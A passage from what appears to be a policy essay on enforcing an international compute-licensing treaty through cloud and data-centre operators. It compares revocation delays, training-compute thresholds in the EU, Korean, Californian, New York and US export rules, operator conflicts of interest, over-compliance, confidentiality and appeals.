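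100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 777,600 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The table applies the same assumptions to other delays.

| Delay | Comparable delay | Operations performed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | None in the sanctions cases | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| 1 day | Britain and Pakistan, for Nabagala | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 9 days | EU, for Nabagala | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 23 days | The EU's nine days plus the 14 between Starling's customer checks | 7.9 × 10²⁵ |
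| 90 days | Time the US rule gives operators for existing services | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

A delay does less immediate damage here than in banking. A listed person can empty an account in minutes, but a training run proceeds at a fixed speed, and in nine days a developer would complete less than a third of a run of 10²⁶ operations. If the regulator acted only when the run had nine days left, however, the developer would finish it before the operator could stop it.

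The results of training are also hard to take back, because developers save copies of a model as they go. A developer that lost its licence on the tenth day could move the latest copy to another operator and continue. The registry would therefore have to alert every operator at the same time, since a single operator with an outdated list of licences could let the training resume.

Short-lived permissions could remove most of the delay. The operator would need a new signed confirmation every day and would stop the run if none arrived, rather than wait for news of a revocation. A developer could then gain at most about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations after losing its licence. But a fault at the registry would halt every licensed run in the world, so the treaty would probably have to allow a grace period of a day or two. Banks could not easily adopt this method, because they would need daily proof that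 each customer was not on a sanctions list.

Existing laws set very different thresholds. The last column shows how soon the cluster in the example would reach each one.

| Law | Threshold | Who has the duty | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations in training | Developer | 2.9 days |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ operations in training | Developer | 29 days |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations in training | Developer | 29 days |
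| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations in training | Developer | 29 days |
| US chip rule | 12,000,000 TPP of capacity supplied to covered companies | Exporter or operator | At once, for a covered customer |

The nine-day delay would allow an unlicensed developer to pass the EU threshold three times over, but not to reach the Korean or American state thresholds. The US chip rule measures capacity, so it applies before any training begins. Its threshold is also much lower in practice, since a cluster of 760 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and over ten years to reach 10²⁶. The lower threshold suits a rule that also aims to limit the running of finished models, but a registry that copied it would have to license far more customers.

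Few other governments use such a number. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only two of the twenty, the EU and South Korea, combine a definition of the models they regulate with a quantitative threshold. Fifteen of the seventeen that define such models rely on a written description or the kind of content a model produces. An operator cannot apply such a description to a customer whose model does not exist yet.

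None of the four AI laws requires a licence before training starts or makes an operator check for one, so a treaty registry would need new legislation even in places with the strictest AI laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required operators of large clusters to identify their customers and be able to shut down those customers' runs, but the governor vetoed it.

Any threshold would also have to change regularly, since better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Egan and Heim want the government to reassess the threshold periodically with industry. An international body that decided by consensus, as the 1267 Committee does, might need years to agree on a lower figure, while developers improved their methods every month.

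### Objections to private enforcement

An operator may depend on revenue from the customer it is supposed to refuse. ByteDance's subsidiary provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, according to Morales. In the revocation example, the developer would pay $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip-hour, so an operator that delayed for nine days would earn about $43 million. To deter that delay, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection would have to exceed $43 million. A penalty the size of Bank of Scotland's would be too small.

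Defenders of private enforcement can answer that regulators need not rely on the operator's honesty, because regulators can compare its reports with its electricity use and the chip makers' sales records. They can also send it a revoked test licence and see whether it refuses the customer, much as the FCA tests banks with altered names. These methods work well against negligence and fairly well against a company that hides one customer, but less well if the operator's own government wants the run to continue.

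The opposite mistake, refusing customers whom the law allows, may appear first. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries after the November rule, and that banks paused loans for related data-centre projects. Some of this is ordinary compliance, because many of these shipments now need a licence. If the halt also covers American-owned data centres, which the rule exempts, it goes further than the law requires, as banks did with Afghanistan.

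A registry could protect licensed developers from such refusals better than the Afghan exemptions protected charities, because a valid licence number would leave the operator little to interpret. But customers below the threshold would have no number to show. If a university or small company planned a run just under the limit, operators might want a licence anyway or prefer not to deal with it.

Confidentiality is a bigger problem in computing than in banking because some operators compete with their customers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent chips to AI developers and also develop their own models. A duty to examine a rival's training run would give them a legal reason to study its methods. Egan and Heim answer that operators could rely on information they already hold for billing, without looking inside the customer's work. This answer is good for counting operations but weaker for classifying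 them, because an operator that doubts a customer's description may need to see more.

The cost of compliance also worries exporters. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, finds that the US Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry, so companies have less help interpreting the rules. This departs from the advice of Egan and Heim, who wanted the government to design its scheme with operators. But even the smallest operator above the American threshold should be able to pay for customer checks, since 760 H100s cost more than $20 million at an assumed $30,000 each. The burden would be harder to justify if a treaty set the threshold much lower.

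Private companies would also carry out decisions that could ruin a developer. The regulator would make the decision, so the developer should be able to challenge it first with the regulator and then in court, without having to sue the operator. If the operator is in another country, the difficulty from the Kadi case arises again. Judges there may want to see why a foreign regulator revoked the licence, and the reasons may include intelligence or a rival company's trade secrets. The treaty could send all such appeals to the courts of the licensing state, but other members would have to trust those courts.

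Governments could reduce their dependence on operators by placing their own inspectors in data centres or by building checks into the chips. Inspectors would help most with clusters that developers own, where no outside company sees the work. Chip-based checks could eventually report a licence holder's computing use without revealing its model. They would do little about chips already in service, which can run for years.
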